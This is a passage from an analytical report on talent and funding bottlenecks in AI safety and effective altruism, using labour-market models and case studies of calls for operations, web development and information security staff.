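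Surveys also let possible grantees ask for money. At the 2024 Forum, organizations reported that they could productively use another $86 million over the next year, with a median of $5 million each. Rethink Priorities excluded one very high answer because that respondent would have passed the money on to other organizations. Organizations have little reason to give a low figure in a survey their funders may read, though that doesn't mean any of them exaggerated.

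A single large funder has advantages. Coefficient Giving can see both how many people its programs train and how many its grantees plan to hire, which no program or employer can see alone. Its staff hear private information about grantees, introduce people who might work together and refer candidates for important posts. It could delay a new fellowship until employers had enough supervisors, or pay for supervisors first. It could also fund a post and the training for it together, as its grants to professors already do.

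A mistake would spread just as efficiently. If a funder's staff wrongly believed that the field needed one kind of researcher, they might say so in an interview, pay a program to train such researchers and give organizations money to hire them. Those organizations would then report demand for them in the next survey. The program, the employers and the survey would all appear to support the funder's belief, although in each case it came from the funder. Something like this may be behind the answers in MATS's 2024 interviews, where funders preferred proposals within established lines of research and employers preferred people to work on those lines.

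Luke Muehlhauser, who has led Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking since about 2019, told the 2023 session that he had put off hiring for several years because he was unsure of the strategy and new roles might disappear. He came to see this as a mistake and wished he had begun expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. Open Philanthropy's first technical grantmakers had left for other work, and Cotra took over only in late 2022. When the largest funder is short of staff, other donors may not fill the gap.

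According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving does not fund some entire categories of projects because of constraints on its public position, and promising work in those categories may struggle to find money. It also advises dozens of other AI safety donors, so the field has fewer independent opinions than donors. Additional funders would help only if they judged projects for themselves.

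In the 2019 thread, a reader suggested that people with a view of the whole field should point out neglected work and recruit for it, perhaps through the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka was hesitant. He worried about losing diversity of opinion and about the corrupting effect of power, and he thought people did worse work when told what to do. He preferred to ask the best people in the field which projects were missing and publish a summary with his own comments. This is also an informal survey, but readers could compare his opinion with the answers and decide for themselves.

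So far the evidence for the danger is stronger than the evidence for the advantage. Open Philanthropy's slow hiring in governance is a documented case of one person's judgment holding back the main funder. By contrast, none of the grant explanations above compares the number of trainees with the number of jobs open to them.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Grantmakers also report a shortage of grantmakers. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including program leaders, advisers and similar roles. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He expected the group to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or at least $17 million to $33 million per person by the narrower count.

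Hazell says that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough to fund go unfunded or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. The shortage dates back to at least 2023, when Muehlhauser said his team was constantly turning down opportunities. It limits what a survey can achieve, because even if every leader names the same gap, a grantmaker still needs time to look into it.

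Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2026), made the most urgent appeal in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that having one fewer grantmaker usually meant the money sat in an account for another year. His team had moved toward "active" grantmaking, in which staff identify a missing project, find a founder and help the founder start. This takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and the team had closed a call for proposals to make room for it.

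Readers challenged the claim on several grounds. Marcus Abramovitch compared about 1,400 people working on AI safety with about 50 grantmakers, or 28 for each, and pointed out that many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many more people could work on AI safety with funding. Abramovitch was not persuaded, and answered that if money was plentiful and good projects were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should leave to run projects.

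The blogger Scott Alexander said he could name five organizations that would each make good use of another $10 million. He had sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where people investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars in grants. If that worked, he did not see why Coefficient Giving's money should sit unused. Muehlhauser answered that an organization might want other donors, might want the money for work that fell below his team's standard, or might be waiting for staff to review it. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five.

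Only the delay in reviewing organizations clearly shows a lack of grantmakers. The stronger argument for hiring more of them is based on active grantmaking, and Aaron Scher, another reader, thought the whole question depended on whether that works. He had not seen strong enough evidence to be confident that it does, and he remarked that nearly everyone thinks they need more capacity. Hazell offered MATS as a success, but many of the best examples he knew were too sensitive to publish. MATS is also not a clear example of active grantmaking, because its founders thought of the program themselves.

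Funders told career advisers about this shortage without waiting for a survey. 80,000 Hours says it wrote its profile *Grantmaking for AI safety* because several funders had told it they feared not finding enough people to handle the coming money. It estimated that the field would need dozens of new grantmakers even if annual giving only doubled from its 2026 level. That would be a large increase for a group of 30 to 60 people, but it is few jobs to advertise to a general audience. Hazell himself wrote that most people in AI safety should do other work.

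## How acting on a reported shortage can produce a surplus

A field can end up with more trained people than jobs even when employers report a shortage honestly and training programs respond sensibly. Economists have studied how this happens among engineers and scientists, who also take years to train and whose employers have often warned of shortages.

### The cobweb model

*A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) gives the classic account of how a shortage can lead to a surplus. The model is named for the cobweb pattern that wages and employment trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), a cycle begins when demand for engineers suddenly rises, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. New engineers take about four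 years to train, so in the meantime wages stay high and employers complain of shortages. The high wages attract more students than employers will hire at that pay. When these students graduate, wages drop and people talk of a glut. Enrollment then falls, and four years later engineers are scarce again.

80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains the cobweb model, drawing on a textbook by the economist George Borjas. The model assumes that training takes time and that students choose a career by what it pays now instead of what it will pay when they graduate. Borjas thought the second assumption more questionable, but he also saw strong evidence of cobwebs in many professions. 80,000 Hours advised readers to look at average pay over many years.

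In AI safety, leaders' survey answers partly replace wages as the signal that draws people in. Wages fall as new people arrive, which discourages others from following, but the shortage reported in a newsletter stays the same however many readers act on it. Nonprofit salaries may also respond little to a surplus, so the main sign of one would probably be more applicants for each job.

### A gap of 40 posts

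A simple version of the model leaves wages out. Suppose that AI safety organizations have a fixed number of posts and 40 of them are empty. Let b be the share of the gap that all programs together fill before the next survey. Then

next gap = (1 − b) × present gap.

A positive gap is a number of empty posts, and a negative gap is a number of trained people without one.

| b | Gap at successive surveys | Result |
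|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 20, 10, 5 | The shortage shrinks steadily |
| 1 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | The shortage ends at once |
| 1.5 | 40, −20, 10, −5 | Surplus and shortage alternate but shrink |
| 2 | 40, −40, 40, −40 | They alternate without shrinking |
| 2.5 | 40, −60, 90, −135 | They alternate and grow |

When b, the ratio of the response to the reported gap, is 1.5, programs train 60 people for 40 posts, which leaves 20 people without work. The field then overreacts to the surplus in the same proportion, so 30 people leave and 10 posts are empty at the next survey.

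Even if each program is cautious, together they can train far too many people. Suppose five programs read the same survey and each trains 20 people, enough to fill half the gap. Together they train 100 people for 40 posts, so b is 2.5 and 60 people have no post. If the field overreacts to this surplus by the same factor, the next survey will show 90 empty posts. In practice the swings could not keep growing, because programs would run out of money or applicants. Eight trainees per program would have filled the gap exactly, but each program would have had to know that four others were responding.

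Slow training makes a surplus more likely. Suppose trainees become available only at the second survey after the one that prompted their training. Each new gap is then the current gap minus b times the gap at the previous survey. Even with b at 0.5, which caused no surplus without the delay, the gap goes 40, 40, 20, 0, −10, −10, −5. The surplus appears because programs train people for posts that earlier trainees are about to fill. With this delay, any b above 0.25 eventually produces a surplus, and the swings grow when b is above 1. Programs could avoid much of this by subtracting people already in training from the reported gap.

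Growth in the number of posts can hide the problem. If organizations add 30 posts between surveys and b is 1.5, the gap goes 40, 10, 25, 17.5 and eventually settles at 20. Leaders would report a steady shortage, and the programs would seem slightly too small. But if growth then stopped, the next survey would find ten people without posts. Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly, so a persistent shortage does not show that programs should expand.

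Nobody can yet reliably estimate b for AI safety. Most of the surveys counted mentions of a skill or averaged ratings, and neither can be converted into a number of vacancies.

### Whether people look ahead

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, challenged the assumption that students consider only current wages. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of their model, which has four equations:

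1. The wage of new graduates depends on how many engineers there are and on changes in demand.
2. The number of students entering engineering depends on the earnings they expect, the appeal of other professions and the number who entered a year earlier.
3. The stock of engineers is last year's stock, minus those who left, plus new entrants.
4. Expected career prospects depend on future earnings, with distant years counting for less.

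In this model, high enrollment discourages others from starting because they expect a crowded market when they graduate. Ryoo and Rosen tried several assumptions about expectations, including the cobweb model's assumption that students look only at current wages. They concluded that students look ahead, so the supply of engineers should swing less than Freeman's model implies. In the formula above, b stays closer to 1 when students allow for everyone else's response.

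The evidence does not entirely support them. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), repeated Freeman's analysis of 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986, and its model closely matched actual enrollment. Both approaches fit the American data reasonably well, so a good fit alone cannot show how students form their expectations.

The number of petroleum engineering graduates has swung widely. According to JPT, a trade magazine for the profession, American universities awarded a peak of 779 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1958, another of 1,529 in 1983 and a third of 2,550 in 2017, when jobs were hard to find. A few years later only about 660 students were due to graduate, and JPT reported that some had several job offers. But the peaks came 25 and 34 years apart, far too long for four years of training to explain. Enrollment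 follows the price of oil after a delay. Training is slow, so changes in demand led to gluts and shortages even if students did not cause the cycle. For AI safety, the equivalent of the oil price may be the budgets of a few large funders.

Ryoo and Rosen also argued that subsidizing technical training ahead of demand is misplaced unless policymakers know more about the future market than the people in it. Free courses and paid fellowships are subsidies of this kind. Coefficient Giving may meet this condition because it knows its own plans, but applicants know much less. An engineering student can look up how many others are enrolled, but the rough estimate of the number of research fellows appeared only in April 2026.

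Employers can also avoid the training delay by recruiting people who already have the skills. Bound, Braga and colleagues modeled firms that could hire new graduates, technical workers from other occupations or people from abroad in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*. They estimated that American computer scientists would have earned 2.8 to 3.8 percent more in 2004 if firms had been unable to hire more foreigners than they did in 1994. The same reasoning suggests smaller swings for AI safety managers, who can often move in from other fields, than for researchers who need years of preparation. Participants in the workshop where Ryoo and Rosen presented their model doubted that it applied to PhDs, because training takes longer, turning points are hard to predict and students may overestimate their own chances of success.

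### The American forecast of a scientist shortage

In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, warned of a very large shortage of scientists and engineers. Its analysts had begun studying the supply in 1984 at the request of a White House office. According to *NSF Review* (Wells, 1992), testimony by an official of Congress's auditing agency, their April 1987 study projected a cumulative "shortfall" of 692,000 bachelor's degrees between 1985 and 2010. Later accounts usually gave the figure as 675,000.

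The word "shortfall" caused much of the trouble. The NSF used it for the difference between an expected number and an actual or revised one. The analysts had started from a fall in the college-age population, their director, Peter House, explained to Mervis in *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*. A fall in degrees below an expected level doesn't show how many jobs employers will be unable to fill, just as a leader's mention of a skill doesn't show that a job is open.

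The NSF nevertheless sent the study to more than 2,000 people and published its results eight more times. Richard Atkinson, president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, relied on an NSF prediction that demand would exceed supply by almost 400,000 in 2000. In *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists*, he suggested that even this might be too low and called for a government program in response.

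The NSF told Congress that nine named people had reviewed the study, but eight of them told the auditors that they had not formally done so, and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials said that by "review" they meant "professional interaction". The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that American schools and universities could produce enough scientists and engineers. It noted that students had responded to changes in demand before, as in the semiconductor boom of the late 1970s.

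Experts quoted in *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1994) said the shortage "has never materialized", and many fields had a surplus. This is strong evidence that a respected institution can repeat a mistaken forecast for years. It is weaker evidence for the cobweb model, because it is unclear how many students chose science in response to the forecast, and the surplus could have had other causes.

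It was also one of many such warnings. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Kuehn and Salzman (2018) trace American fears of an engineer shortage from the 1940s into this century, including a high point after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Economists who examined wages, employment and graduations at the time found little sign of a shortage in the usual sense. Kuehn and Salzman found little growth in engineers' median pay from 2005 to 2014, except in a few fields such as petroleum.

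Some agencies keep training grants separate from forecasts. According to the *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* on the supply of scientists and engineers, the NSF's education directorate awards fellowships to outstanding people for the country's long-term benefit, "not as a solution to perceived short-term personnel needs".

### Too few supervisors for the trainees

A surplus can also exist alongside a shortage, without any cycle. Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each take on one new junior a year. If programs train 300 people in a year, 200 of them will not find a place, while leaders truthfully report a shortage of senior researchers, as those MATS interviewed in late 2025 did. If programs mistake this for a general shortage of researchers and train another 100 people, 300 will not find a place.

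If nobody gives up, the queue for the 100 places grows to 500 people in the second year and 1,100 in the fifth, so an applicant's chance falls from one in three in the first year to one in 11 by then. Hiring juniors eventually adds supervisors. If juniors could supervise after five years and none left, the field would have 200 seniors in year six and 300 in year seven, when there would be enough places for that year's new trainees. But 1,100 people from earlier years would still be waiting.

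Academic hiring works in much this way. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering* models American professorships as opening only when professors leave or universities add posts, however many people earn PhDs. *Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* calculates that if 500 anthropologists finish doctorates each year and compete for 100 jobs, as many as 2,000 could be waiting for one after five years.

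Xue and Larson (2015), in *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, compared the science and engineering job market to a city where taxis line up at one stand and passengers at another, so citywide totals explain little. They estimated that each engineering professor produces 6.9 new PhDs on average over a career. If the number of posts stays constant, only one in 6.9 can become a professor. Yet a large government contractor could not find enough American citizens with doctorates in nuclear engineering, although it needed only about a dozen.

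This kind of surplus can last. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports that the number of new PhDs per professor rose by an average of 8.6 percent a year from 2006, then stayed about level from 2015 to 2021 instead of falling back.

According to the National Academies, surpluses arise partly because research grants pay for graduate students whether or not anyone will later need more PhDs. Fellowships carry the same risk, because a program with a larger grant can admit more fellows even if no employer has added a post. Repeated temporary positions can also hide a surplus for a while. In biology, more than 80 percent of new PhDs went on to postdoctoral work, which delayed their entry into the regular job market.

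Norway has a recent example. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *Stadig flere ingeniører er arbeidsledige* ("More and more engineers are unemployed"), an engineers' union put unemployment among 2025 graduates at 9.41 percent, twice the previous year's rate. An employers' federation was more worried about a lack of engineers, and estimated that its members had been short of 7,450 engineering and technical staff in 2024. The union's president suggested that employers want experience that new graduates don't have. Layoffs in the oil industry also contributed to the unemployment.

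### Telling a cycle from a lasting mismatch

| What to check | Cycle | Lasting mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Who is scarce and who is plentiful | The same kind of worker, at different times | Experienced people and beginners, at the same time |
| Reported gap over several surveys | Disappears or reverses after roughly the time it takes to train | Stays, usually for senior staff |
| Applicants per junior post | Rise and fall | Rise or stay high |
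| Program intake | Grows after a reported shortage and shrinks after a surplus | Can keep growing while junior posts do not |

No single survey can separate the two, and even a series of surveys may mislead. The fall in demand for operations staff between 2018 and 2019 looks like a cycle, but a change in respondents could produce the same pattern. Leaders also mostly report whom they lack, not how many suitable people they turned away. Applicant numbers, recorded separately for junior and senior posts, would be more informative.

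A field can have both a shortage and a surplus, and a hiring cycle can cause this mismatch. In Rigzone's *USA Oil, Gas Hiring Remains Disciplined*, a recruiter said that experienced engineers were the hardest to find and that fewer young ones were entering the industry than a decade earlier. When few beginners enter an industry for several years, it will probably lack experienced people later.

Cutting the number of trainees would show most clearly whether a surplus comes from a cycle or from a limit on supervised places. In the example of a cycle, where programs train 60 people for 40 posts, halving the intake leaves ten posts empty. Where 300 trainees compete for 100 supervised places, halving the intake still leaves 150 people, and employers would fill every place.

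## What followed the calls for operations, web and information security staff

Three calls for staff are old enough to check for signs of a cycle. Several EA organizations wanted web developers in 2016, 80,000 Hours called for operations staff in 2018, and two grantmakers appealed for information security experts in 2019. AI safety organizations were only some of the employers seeking these staff. Operations has the most evidence because people argued about that call for years, whereas leaders had almost stopped mentioning web developers by 2019.

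### How operations became a bottleneck

In August 2016, a year before its survey at the EA Leaders Forum, 80,000 Hours asked 16 organizations which kinds of staff they were looking to hire. Six wanted operations staff, ten wanted generalist researchers, seven wanted managers and seven wanted web developers, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). In written comments, one leader asked for "competent (experienced!) generalists, as opposed to competent, young up-and-comers", and another asked for experienced people, especially in operations.

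80,000 Hours later said that operations had ranked near the middle in its 2017 survey. Yet in March 2018 it published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism*, which Todd wrote with Roman Duda, according to EA Forum's *Operations*. 80,000 Hours has since revised the article and retitled it *Operations management in high-impact organisations*. The current version still relies largely on the 2017 survey and on advice from 12 people who had worked in operations.

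A middling result could support that title because 80,000 Hours ranked skills by what leaders wanted for their own organizations and left out answers that did not describe a type of job, such as good calibration. Operations then came third, after generalist researchers and managers. But it had only ten mentions, the same number as administrators and as math and statistics experts, and the article's list of top needs omits the last group. There was a reasonable case for ranking operations higher, since administrators do similar work. The two categories together had 20 mentions, as many as generalist researchers, although some leaders may have chosen both.

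Most of the 12 advisers had worked at CEA, MIRI or the research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and knew the work first-hand, but people who have made a career in operations are also likely to think it is important. The survey's estimates of what a recent hire was worth did not separate operations from other jobs, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers specifically about operations staff. Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, estimated that a good junior hire was worth $300,000 and a senior one $5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute said that a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants.

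The article gave several causes for the shortage. Funding had grown suddenly, and a team that goes from five people to more than 30 needs systems it didn't need before. The movement attracted researchers and software engineers more readily than people who liked running things. Universities also fixed the pay of their operations staff, often at levels too low to compete with business.

80,000 Hours doubted that employers could solve the problem by hiring people from outside effective altruism, except for work such as accounting and legal advice. In its experience, outsiders left more often and struggled to make decisions that depended on an organization's values. Some of the 12 advisers thought this mattered less than 80,000 Hours did.

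Leaders put operations first in June 2018, three months after 80,000 Hours published its article, and 80,000 Hours called the result "consistent with" what it had published. Leaders who had read the article were not giving an independent opinion. Thirteen of the 37 respondents worked at 80,000 Hours or at one of five organizations whose staff had advised on the article. 80,000 Hours also released podcast episodes about operations on June 22 and July 11, 2018, according to its *Operations at high impact organisations*. In the first, Tara Mac Aulay, who ran CEA, discussed what 80,000 Hours had got wrong in the article, and the episode's description pointed listeners to open operations jobs at CEA.

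Some of the rise in mentions of operations probably reflected a real need. Organizations were growing, and leaders might not have listed operations as a need for their own organization merely because of an article. But mentions of operations rose by 78 percent between the two surveys, while mentions of all skills together rose by about 16 percent and mentions of administrators fell slightly. If the rise came only from growth in administrative work, leaders should have wanted more administrators too. The article may have led leaders to describe a variety of problems as operations.

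### The shortage eases and returns

By 2019 operations had dropped to sixth. 80,000 Hours lightly edited the article in 2020, with a note at the top describing it as somewhat out of date. Thanks to the article and other efforts, more people in the movement had become interested in operations, and hiring from outside the movement also seemed easier than before. Several recent hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer positions were open, and those that did open were more competitive. A staff member said more cautiously that operations staff were a bit easier to find than before but still hard to find.

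The note gives the article some of the credit, and the timing fits. But it also credits outside hiring, which 80,000 Hours had expected to fail in most cases. Employers may have ended part of the shortage by no longer requiring commitment to EA. An operations worker made a similar point around January 2021 in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, writing that many EA organizations had hired successfully from outside, which should make readers more skeptical that these jobs need committed EA members. The writer also noted that people were discussing operations careers less. With only a few vacancies a year, there was little reason to promote them to a community of more than 10,000 people.

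80,000 Hours also published less on the subject after 2018. Its archive lists items it dates to four months of 2018, none from 2019 and only an updated article on building the movement from 2020. 80,000 Hours removed operations from its list of priority paths as well. A staff member later explained that working at EA organizations was already on the list and included operations, so the removal did not simply reflect a judgment that the shortage had ended.

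Around January 2022, someone who worked in policy asked on the movement's forum whether the note was wrong. Senior people at three or more organizations had told this person that a lack of operations skills was holding back valuable projects. A member of Open Philanthropy's hiring team agreed, and could easily think of more than ten organizations or projects that had recently reported trouble hiring for operations. Over the previous year, this staff member had received more requests for operations referrals than for any other kind. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the shortage might have worsened after easing by early 2020, and wanted another survey of leaders to check. 80,000 Hours later added a line to the article attributing the greater need to the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022.

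A manager who had hired operations staff at two organizations said they had never seen a shortage, and recalled that several other people working in operations had also been surprised when 80,000 Hours made it a priority. A hiring round in about 2018 drew more than 50 applications worth looking at. By 2022, rounds regularly drew more than 100, and the number of highly skilled candidates in each had risen from two or three to about ten. These figures come from two different employers, so they are a rough guide to the change.

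Both organizations hired remotely, which the manager thought might explain the difference. An employer that requires people to live in San Francisco or London on a modest salary has far fewer candidates than one that can hire anywhere. If that is the explanation, the 2018 call generalized from the difficulties of employers with offices in expensive cities, and the article's remarks about university pay support this reading. After reading the other replies, the manager added a note accepting that unmet demand was probably greater than the original comment suggested.

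Some of the disagreement was about the word "operations", which Habryka had already complained about in 2019. The person who raised the question meant people who could run an organization, but the manager thought it odd to describe founders and executives that way. A former operations worker at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley rated the need for each role separately, from 0 (too many people) to 10 (a dire shortage). Personal assistants and chiefs of staff scored 9, managers 8, and chief operating officers and project managers 7. Junior project managers scored 5, because plenty of bright students wanted to help. On these ratings, an employer could report a severe shortage while a graduate who had followed the 2018 advice found too few openings.

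### Operations in 2026

80,000 Hours filed a new career review under operations in April 2026. That month, the EA Forum carried at least three posts about the difficulty of hiring operations staff and field-builders, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. One was Kairos and Constellation's announcement of the Generator Residency. The overview's compiler, who had also interviewed five senior operations professionals, thought heads of operations and chiefs of staff were the scarcest. Employers wanted someone both experienced and committed to the mission, but the candidates were mostly "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". By anecdotal accounts, many generalist vacancies attracted hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom met the employer's expectations.

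Employers' hiring problems differed. In 2026 interviews, someone who matches candidates with employers said about half the jobs they filled in a year were close to operations. But a leader at a small, established research organization did not count operations hiring among its main problems. The organization had recently filled a gap through a referral.

Much of the demand comes from organizations growing. According to *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for a chief of staff, 80,000 Hours had 15 operations staff and planned to have more than 20 in 2026. Koehler (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, gave its total staff as 50, so about 30% of them worked in operations. At that proportion, an organization growing from 50 people to 100 would need 15 more operations staff. The operations team's work at 80,000 Hours ranges from finance to security systems, and no single training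 course would prepare people for all of it.

Operations shortages therefore appeared in 2018, in 2021–22 and in 2026, each time after funding had increased. Funding explains this timing better than training delays do. Under the cobweb model, people would have left operations after competition increased around 2020, and too few would have remained to meet employers' later needs. But the hiring manager's figures show more applicants in 2022 than in 2018. 80,000 Hours also thought a capable person with the right mindset could learn operations fairly quickly, which makes the long training delay that produces a cobweb unlikely.

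The model fits 2018 to 2020 better. People responded to a widely advertised shortage, and by the time of the note they were competing for fewer openings. It isn't possible to tell how much of that came from new applicants and how much from employers filling their posts with outsiders.

### Web developers

Seven organizations wanted web developers in 2016, but 80,000 Hours had been discouraging people from software careers because the movement seemed to have too many engineers. In September 2016 a staff member wrote *Is the community short of software engineers after all?* Five organizations had been trying to hire engineers who shared the movement's aims: 80,000 Hours, CEA, the charities GiveDirectly and New Incentives, and Wave, a startup. None seemed to have found it easy. In its own search, 80,000 Hours had to choose between experienced engineers from outside the movement and members with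 less than a year of experience.

The staff member suggested that few of the movement's many engineers had become skilled enough, or that they preferred to earn to give. Engineers who replied gave their own reasons. One data scientist with more than two years' experience did not want to leave Chicago, worried about pay, and expected to spend the day maintaining WordPress websites. The jobs also seemed to need people who build the visible part of a website, while the data scientist, like many of the engineers 80,000 Hours had talked to, worked on data and servers.

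Readers argued longest about pay. One reply put the salaries at 25 to 75 percent of the market rate, though Wave offered $90,000 to $180,000 plus shares, close to what other startups paid. The 80,000 Hours staff member said salary had rarely decided the organization's negotiations with shortlisted candidates. Another reader pointed out that people put off by the salary would never have applied. Every talent-needs survey has this weakness, since leaders can report a lack of candidates without knowing whether higher pay would attract some. But Wave also found hiring tricky despite its higher pay, so pay was not the whole explanation. It rejected EA candidates mainly because they lacked technical experience or speed, and sometimes because it feared that too many EA members would make other staff feel like outsiders.

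By 2018 web development was near the bottom of the leaders' list, but the number of employers who wanted web developers may have changed little while the surveys reached more people and offered more skills to choose from. Seven organizations wanted web developers in 2016, eight leaders named them as a need of their own organization in 2017, and six did so in 2018. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the first counts organizations and the others count people, several of whom could work at the same place. No leader named web developers as a need of the movement as a whole in 2017 or 2018. Mentions of web development fell almost to zero in 2019.

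A small organization often needs just one web developer. GiveDirectly, for example, was advertising for its only full-time technologist, and after filling that job it would have had no reason to report a shortage again. Such demand can disappear after a few hires. If a training program had responded to the 2016 survey with a single cohort of 20 people, it would have trained nearly three for each organization that was looking.

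The surveys did not record who filled the posts, if anyone did. 80,000 Hours suspected that web development scored low in 2018 because the movement already had many people with the skill. But 80,000 Hours had trouble hiring two years earlier, which suggests that having many programmers was not enough, unless some had since gained experience.

### Information security

Information security is the protection of computer systems and data from theft or tampering. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, both then at Open Philanthropy, called for more people to enter the field in June 2019, four years before AI safety experts ranked it first. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), they wrote that states or criminals might steal an advanced AI system or research on dangerous pathogens. Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for an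 expert to advise its grantees, without success.

They had several explanations for the failure. Security experts could earn six- or seven-figure salaries at large companies, and working for a funder would bring them less prestige. The job did not match a standard title, and Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge candidates well. It was also unusually cautious about hiring, because the person would learn where its grantees were vulnerable. More training would help with only some of these difficulties.

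Unlike most leaders who reported shortages, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated the number of jobs. They thought there was demand for about three to 15 people in 2019, more likely than not for over 25 within ten years, and plausibly for over 75. They advised readers to train at a company such as Google, or perhaps in government, and to switch only if they could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. One reader reported being about to start a six-month security placement at Google, having applied because of the post.

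Another reader had hired security consultants and found it no harder than other hiring. The reply was that these jobs were closer to that of a security officer, who would have to plan for attacks by states. An employer could easily find someone to apply standard protections and still not find someone who could do that planning.

80,000 Hours was slow to act on the call for security staff. In January 2023 one of its career reviews described security jobs as underrated, and that April it made information security a priority path. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023) reported that people in key organizations, particularly AI companies, often said these roles were important but hard to fill. It also cited an official forecast that employment of American security analysts would grow by 35 percent from 2021 to 2031. Someone who followed the advice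 and failed to find a job in AI safety would therefore still have a valuable skill. The advice protects applicants better than the 2018 advice on operations, although operations skills are also useful elsewhere.

The ranking by AI safety experts came later in 2023. As with operations, a survey seemed to confirm advice that 80,000 Hours had already given. The questionnaire went to people at organizations including OpenAI and DeepMind, so the original evidence and the confirmation may have come partly from the same employers. Open Philanthropy's failure to fill a post in 2018 is better evidence of a real shortage.

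Security skills were still in demand in 2026. Nearly half of AI companies' posts on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for them, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which drew on the analysis *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*. If AI companies placed only a tenth of the 3,654 postings, about 180 of their posts would have asked for security skills, more than twice the number Zabel and Muehlhauser had thought plausible. The comparison is rough, because Zabel and Muehlhauser counted jobs focused on catastrophic risk, and many of the advertised jobs may have asked only for some knowledge of security. The share may also overstate AI companies' demand for these skills, because 80,000 Hours chose which jobs to list and made security a priority path soon after the data begin.

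Few programs train people for this work. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* lists a research fellowship that the organization Heron runs for professionals, a week-long bootcamp and the ERA Fellowship. Coefficient Giving also pays for individual career changes and security workshops. Most of these options help people who already know security to learn about AI. 80,000 Hours considers this the easier direction, writing that experienced specialists are closer to being qualified "than almost anyone being trained from scratch".

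The small number of programs may therefore be less of a failure than it looks. A three-month fellowship cannot give someone years of experience defending systems, but a short course might persuade someone who already has that experience to change jobs. 80,000 Hours tells experienced security staff to start applying now. But Open Philanthropy's difficulty in judging candidates remains, since most AI safety leaders still have little practical security experience, and many organizations have few security staff who could supervise a newcomer.

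The 2026 overview said that new AI security programs would probably be valuable, but that this depended on how AI models that can find software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos, would change security work.

### Comparing the three calls

| Staff | Call | Response | Result | Signs of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 80,000 Hours' article of March 2018; leaders ranked operations first that June | More interest within the movement; employers also hired outsiders | Easier hiring by 2020; new shortages reported around January 2022 and in April 2026 | Some from 2018 to 2020; later shortages followed funding and mainly concerned senior staff |
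| Web developers | Seven of 16 organizations in August 2016 | An appeal to experienced engineers | Near the bottom in 2018; almost no mentions in 2019 | None clear; demand was small and may have ended with a few hires |
| Information security | Zabel and Muehlhauser in June 2019; a priority path from April 2023 | A few programs, mostly for people with experience | Still scarce in 2026 | None; the shortage of experienced people has lasted since at least 2018 |

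Operations is the only one of the three fields where employers reported a shortage, then relief, then another shortage. Most of the evidence on operations and security is still consistent with a lasting shortage of experienced people. Nobody has published applicant numbers for junior security jobs, which would show whether there are already too many beginners.

Job advertisements may understate the demand for senior staff. In 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, most posts were for people with one to nine years of experience, and fewer were at senior level. But employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience, and they may not advertise those jobs publicly.

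## What hiring rounds and job seekers report

Employers see only the applications they receive, so they can't tell how someone who applied to many employers fared overall. A few applicants have published detailed records that help show this. Some programs have also released admissions figures.

### Twenty applications without an offer

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, posted in early 2019, lists 20 applications over 12 months and no offers. The anonymous author had placed 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work. The author guessed that looking for openings and sorting out visa questions would roughly double that. Employers paid for some of the time in four of the 20 cases.

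The details make the total look a little less bleak. The author withdrew from three applications, including one to be chief operating officer at Ought, an AI research organization, because of visa problems. Two others were speculative applications to organizations, one of which decided not to hire anybody and one of which never replied. Another was for a grant. That leaves 14 jobs for which an employer considered and rejected the author, five of them at what seemed to be the last stage. Someone who gets that far so often is probably close to what employers want, and a few more openings might have been enough. Most of the posts were in grantmaking, research management or building the movement, and only a few involved AI, so the account is better evidence about EA hiring than about AI safety.

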